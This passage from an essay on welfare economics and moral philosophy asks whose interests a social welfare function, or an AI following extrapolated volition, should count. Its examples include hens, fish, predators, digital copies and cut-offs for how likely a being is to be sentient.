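
W = Σ(uᵢ − c) + Σ(vⱼ − c)

Here uᵢ is the welfare of person i, vⱼ is the welfare of animal j, and c is the critical level. If c is 2, a hen with a welfare of 3 adds 1 to the total, and a hen with a welfare of 1 subtracts 1, even though her life is worth living. Because of this subtraction, officials can't raise the total indefinitely by adding lives that are barely good.

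In the model, people eat either grain or animals, and the animals eat grain. Feeding the animals more than they need to survive makes them better off but leaves less grain for people and doesn't improve the meat. Depending on the numbers, the best policy may involve a lot of meat from animals with the minimum level of welfare, or no meat and no farm animals. The market won't lead to the best outcome, because only people buy things. As Carlier and Treich explain, a tax on meat would reduce the number of animals but give nobody a reason to feed the remaining ones better. Blackorby and Donaldson therefore concluded that food production needs direct controls, such as a bill of rights for farm animals.

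A farmer's interest in keeping animals healthy can't replace these controls. *Animal Welfare Economics* (Lusk and Norwood 2011) argues that producers won't maximise animals' welfare even if it is closely related to output.

Johansson-Stenman (2018) took a more general approach in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, extending the usual theory so that animals' welfare could count directly, whether or not human altruism towards them was also included. The article also reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,072 people in Sweden, of whom 49.3 per cent said that animal suffering should count equally with human suffering, 43.5 per cent said less and 3.2 per cent said more. Only 4 per cent thought it should count solely through human altruism or not at all. But the answers may overstate support for equality. According to Faunalytics' *Making Space For Animals In Conventional Welfare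 Economics*, a closer analysis of the responses implied that people wanted animals to count for less than humans, and Johansson-Stenman acknowledged several possible biases.

The most practical of these models is for a tax on meat. In *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, Espinosa and Treich (2024) treat a farm animal's welfare as a side effect that the price of meat leaves out. They calculate the levy that would correct the price and find that, even under cautious assumptions, it would make the most intensive farms unprofitable. The levy would be much higher for chickens and pigs than for cows.

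Whether the levy is a tax or a subsidy depends on whether the theory uses total or average welfare. Under total utilitarianism, it is a subsidy if the animals' lives are worth living, because buying more meat brings more good lives into existence. Under average utilitarianism, it is a tax whenever people are better off than the animals. Harsanyi preferred the average to the sum. For a policy on meat, that choice hardly matters when only people are counted, because their number stays the same, but it matters a great deal when hens are counted too. If a hundred people have a welfare of 10 each and a hundred hens have 2 each, the total is 1,200 and the average is 6. Without the hens, the total falls to 1,000 but the average rises to 10.

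### Putting a hen on a human scale

All these models need numbers for animals' welfare, and critics may reasonably doubt that anyone can supply them. Harsanyi inferred the strength of people's preferences from the risks they would take, and scientists can learn something similar about animals by making them choose. If a hen gives up some grain to reach a perch, the perch is worth at least that much grain to her. An economist can then multiply the amount of grain by its market price and compare the hen's preference with a shopper's savings.

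But people set the price of grain, so if it doubled, the hen's wish for a perch would appear to double too, though the hen hadn't changed. Dusel and Wieck also note that the economic models based on animals' preferences are still basic and don't yet use the results of choice experiments. Some choices may be bad for the animal, as smoking is for people. That seems a reason to idealise animals' preferences rather than ignore them, and Dusel and Wieck think idealising them is possible.

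Comparing one species with another is harder. Researchers who measure welfare by pleasure and pain often ask how wide a range of good and bad feeling each species is capable of. If a human's range is set at 1, the review's estimates for a chicken run from about 0.000003 to 0.332. The top figure is Bob Fischer's median, and his own estimates run from 0.002 to 0.869. Many of the lower estimates are based only on neuron counts. Suppose that nobody doubts a cock's feelings matter, and that it would lose 20 in the pit if its range were as wide as a person's. With one neuron-based estimate, 0.0035, the loss is 0.07, so Harsanyi's total is 0.93 and the fight goes ahead. With Fischer's median, the loss is 6.64 and the total is −5.64.

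Fischer's estimates rest on a list of mental and emotional capacities that somebody has to choose. It would be odd to mark down a solitary animal for lacking romantic love. As the philosopher Tatjana Višak observes, a list written from a dog's point of view might mark people down for their poor sense of smell. Višak also argues that the problem is different for preference theories, since satisfying a preference means the same thing for any species. That would remove one reason for discounting the hen, though officials would still have to find out how strong her preferences are.

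They could avoid all this by asking the public how much an animal should count. But in an earlier survey of 651 Americans by Lusk and Norwood, the average answers of different groups equated one human's suffering with that of between 8,489 and 14,310 farm animals. At a weight of one in 10,000, a loss of 20 becomes 0.002, so although the animal is officially in the base, its protection again depends on people's concern.

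A wide range of estimates is a good reason for caution about close decisions, but not for leaving animals out. Leaving them out amounts to using an estimate of exactly zero, which is lower than any in the review. Many decisions also don't require a precise figure. For example, Dworkin's test forbids the dogfight whether the dog's loss is 3 or 300.

### What a squirrel would want on reflection

Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want after reflection. Moret proposes extending this to all present and future sentient beings. Under this version, called sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would pursue what they would all agree on after the same kind of reflection.

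Moret includes in the base every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, on the ground that some chance of harming someone is worse than none. This answers the worry that people who want mammals in the base might be wrong about whether mammals matter, because an official who leaves mammals out also risks being wrong.

In a reply to online critics, Moret adopted the philosopher Jeff Sebo's principle for weighting a being's interests, which multiplies the probability that the being is sentient by the strength its interest would have if it were. If a dust mite had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient, and would lose 1 from a cleaning spray if it were, its loss would count as 0.001. The 20p in the dogfight example is calculated the same way.

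The AI would work out what a squirrel would want on reflection by improving a model of the squirrel's mind, without changing the squirrel itself. Yudkowsky proposed this method for people, and Moret argues that if it is possible with human minds, it should be possible with simpler ones. A squirrel can't reflect on its values, but people can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so in both cases the AI has to add the missing abilities to the model.

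The comparison between squirrels and people isn't quite fair, because people have opinions about which changes would improve them, and Yudkowsky's plan relies on those opinions. Fred, for example, hoped to become someone who hated nobody. A squirrel presumably has no such opinions, so whoever designs the procedure has to choose how to change it. A squirrel given a philosopher's curiosity might want quite different things from one given only more information about its food.

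This uncertainty matters less for the worst harms. No plausible improvement to the dog's mind would make it want to be torn apart in a pit. Moret similarly expects that the desire to escape unbearable suffering is about the strongest any sentient being can have.

### Predators and other unwelcome wishes

Some members of a wider base would want to eat other members. A cat's wish to catch a mouse passes both tests, because it is no more malicious than the shopper's wish for chicken and it concerns the cat's own food. If the cat gains 3 and the mouse loses 20, the wish counts, but the mouse's loss easily outweighs it. Moret gives much the same answer to people who fear that including predators would give an AI violent goals, arguing that the victims would also be in the base and their wishes would count heavily against the violence.

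If this is right, though, stopping the cat would also raise the total. Carlier and Treich report that the economist Tyler Cowen accepts some of this conclusion. Predators kill more animals than their killing sustains, so Cowen thinks they generally lower the total, except where they save their prey from starving. He doesn't propose policing all predation, but suggests that governments could begin by ending programmes that help carnivores multiply.

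Many people find the idea of intervening between cats and mice absurd or worse. Martha Nussbaum considers the idea of intervention morally repugnant, and Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson think wild animals have a right to run their own lives. A utilitarian can reply that leaving the cat alone may produce the higher total, because people have often caused ecological disasters by interfering with nature. But that reply depends on the intervention being risky. Anyone who would still object to a safe one needs a constraint on pursuing the higher total, because under Dworkin's test a wish about how cats and mice should live is external and wouldn't count.

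Mild preferences can also be a problem if enough beings have them. One critic of Moret's proposal imagined a vast alien civilisation whose members slightly dislike that we exist. To use invented numbers, a trillion aliens might each lose 0.1 if we continue to exist, while eight billion people would each lose 10 if we were eliminated. The aliens' total loss would be 100 billion and ours would be 80 billion, so adding up the losses would favour getting rid of us.

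The aliens' dislike of us is Williams's prejudiced majority on a larger scale, and it shows that counting more beings doesn't remove the need to exclude some preferences. Dworkin's test excludes the dislike because it is about us. Harsanyi's 1977 ban on antisocial preferences might not, since a mild distaste isn't obviously antisocial in his sense, but his later ban would.

### Minds that someone can copy

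The sheer number of beings counted can be a problem even when nobody bears any ill will. One estimate that Carlier and Treich cite puts the number of fish at about a quadrillion, and another, based on neurons, equates a year of human life with about 10,700 years of fish life. Together, these estimates imply that the world's fish should carry as much weight as some 93 billion people. Anyone who thinks fish matter at all has to take that seriously, although at least nobody created the fish to influence the result.

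Digital minds are different. Moret cites Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on how cheaply people could copy them. Suppose Caleb wants to build a data centre on the park of a town with 1,000 residents, each of whom would lose 2. He makes N copies of a digital mind that enjoys running, and each copy would gain 1 from the extra computing power. If the officials give the copies a 0.1 chance of mattering, the total is

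W = 0.1N − 2,000

With more than 20,000 copies, Caleb gets his data centre. If the officials reduced p to 0.01, he would need more than 200,000, so their scepticism only raises the number of copies he has to buy. Neither test excludes the copies' preferences. Dworkin could exclude a wish for Caleb to be rich as external, but the copies want computing power for themselves.

The World Bank's *The Yayflies Conclusion* uses a similar case from a novel to introduce the animal-welfare levy. The yayflies are genetically engineered gnats that feel nothing but euphoria for the few hours of their adult lives. A utilitarian who adds up welfare seems bound to approve of breeding them in enormous numbers. A critical level c above 0.01 would avoid this if each gnat's whole life were worth 0.01, because each new gnat would then lower the total. But a critical level would not help the town once the copies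 existed, because the officials would subtract the same amount for each copy whether or not they approved the data centre, so the subtraction couldn't affect their choice.

Moret saw that an AI required to satisfy all the beings who would exist after it acted could fill the world with digital minds that were very easy to please, and these would outweigh everyone else. Moret's solution is for the AI to consider, at each moment, only the beings who exist then. They decide whether to create new ones, knowing that the new ones will join the base. Before Caleb's copies exist, for example, only the existing members' wishes count, and the residents can foresee what would happen to their park.

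This works if the AI controls who comes into existence. It doesn't help officials who find 20,001 copies already running in Caleb's garage. They could make all the copies share one individual's weight, but then the suffering of 20,001 minds would count no more than the suffering of one. Controlling copying in advance would be better, perhaps through licences like those Birch proposes.

Moret's rule also delays protection for future victims. If Caleb proposes to create a thousand digital minds for the pit, their losses don't count when he asks, because they don't exist yet. Moret expects the AI to rescue such minds almost at once, since they join the base as soon as they exist and want desperately not to suffer. But if a digital mind lived for only a second, and the officials next added up the figures an hour later, it would have suffered and died without ever being counted.

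Counting digital minds could even harm them. Moret worries that an AI that valued their interests might create a great many of them and then fail to detect that some were suffering. An AI that cared less about digital minds would have less reason to create them.

### Who has to agree

Arbital defends a human base partly because people have to agree on it. Alice might like a powerful AI to follow her own reflective wishes, but she can't expect Carol and Dennis to prefer hers to Bob's. The obvious compromise is to include everyone's wishes. Animals aren't parties to this compromise, because they don't fund the project, give it permission, or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. If Alice cares about animals, she can use her share of influence to protect them, and Arbital suggests that it may be fair to expect this of her when other people don't care.

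Moret replies that many humans have no bargaining power either, such as small children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and people who have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky still includes them all. If the powerful had chosen the base a few centuries ago, they might well have left out a large part of humanity and thought this reasonable.

A defender of counting only living humans can answer that this boundary is easy to identify and hard to move, so nobody inside it has to wonder who will be excluded next. Including all sentient beings would instead lead to endless arguments about whether to include insects. Moret accepts that the human boundary is simpler but doubts that simplicity matters much, since following one person's wishes would be simpler still.

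The argument from agreement explains why people might settle on a human base, but it gives much less reason to think they should. The people who make an agreement can include others who take no part in making it, as parents do when they agree on a school for their children. Dworkin's objection to a wicked base also applies, because slave-owners can reach a stable agreement among themselves.

The argument is stronger as practical advice. Moret concedes that if some of the people in charge strongly prefer a human base, trying to impose a wider one might provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. Partly for this reason, Moret argues that the wider base would be better if we could bring it about, but leaves open whether anyone should try.

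### The next outsider

Moret quotes Seth Baum, who identified three decisions that an AI's designers can't leave to the machine: standing (whose views or interests to include), measurement (how to identify them), and aggregation (how to combine them). In the formula W = Σuᵢ, these are the choice of B, the choice of a method for finding each uᵢ, and the choice to add. If the designers told the AI to find out who ought to have standing, they would still have to tell it whose opinions to consult, or what would count as a right answer.

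A base that included every being that can be harmed or benefited would by definition have no outsiders, and so no gap. But nobody knows exactly which beings those are, so a usable rule needs a cut-off. Moret's rule leaves out beings whose chance of sentience is negligible. Carlier and Treich cite a review that puts the likelihood of consciousness in plants at effectively zero, which seems a good reason to leave plants out. The decision is much harder for insects, because there are so many of them that giving each one even a tiny weight could change climate policy.

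The old problem returns at the cut-off. Suppose the officials admit any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, and three people like Ana object to a fight. If the victim has exactly that chance, Harsanyi's test on the relational reading excludes Ben's malice, and the total is 2 − 3 − 0.02 = −1.02. If the victim's chance is slightly lower, it is an outsider, so Ben's 4 counts in full and the total is 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. The fight then goes ahead, even though this victim is almost as likely to suffer as the first.

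Tomasik's willingness to give even a thermostat a minute weight suggests a way to avoid the cut-off. Everything that behaves at all as if it had preferences could be counted, with a weight as small as the evidence required. But then someone who turned the thermostat down to spite it would have an external preference about another counted being, and Dworkin's test would exclude his whole wish, however little the thermostat counted. To avoid this, officials would need a second boundary around the beings that the tests protect. Preferences about a being just outside that boundary would escape the tests, even though the being was counted.
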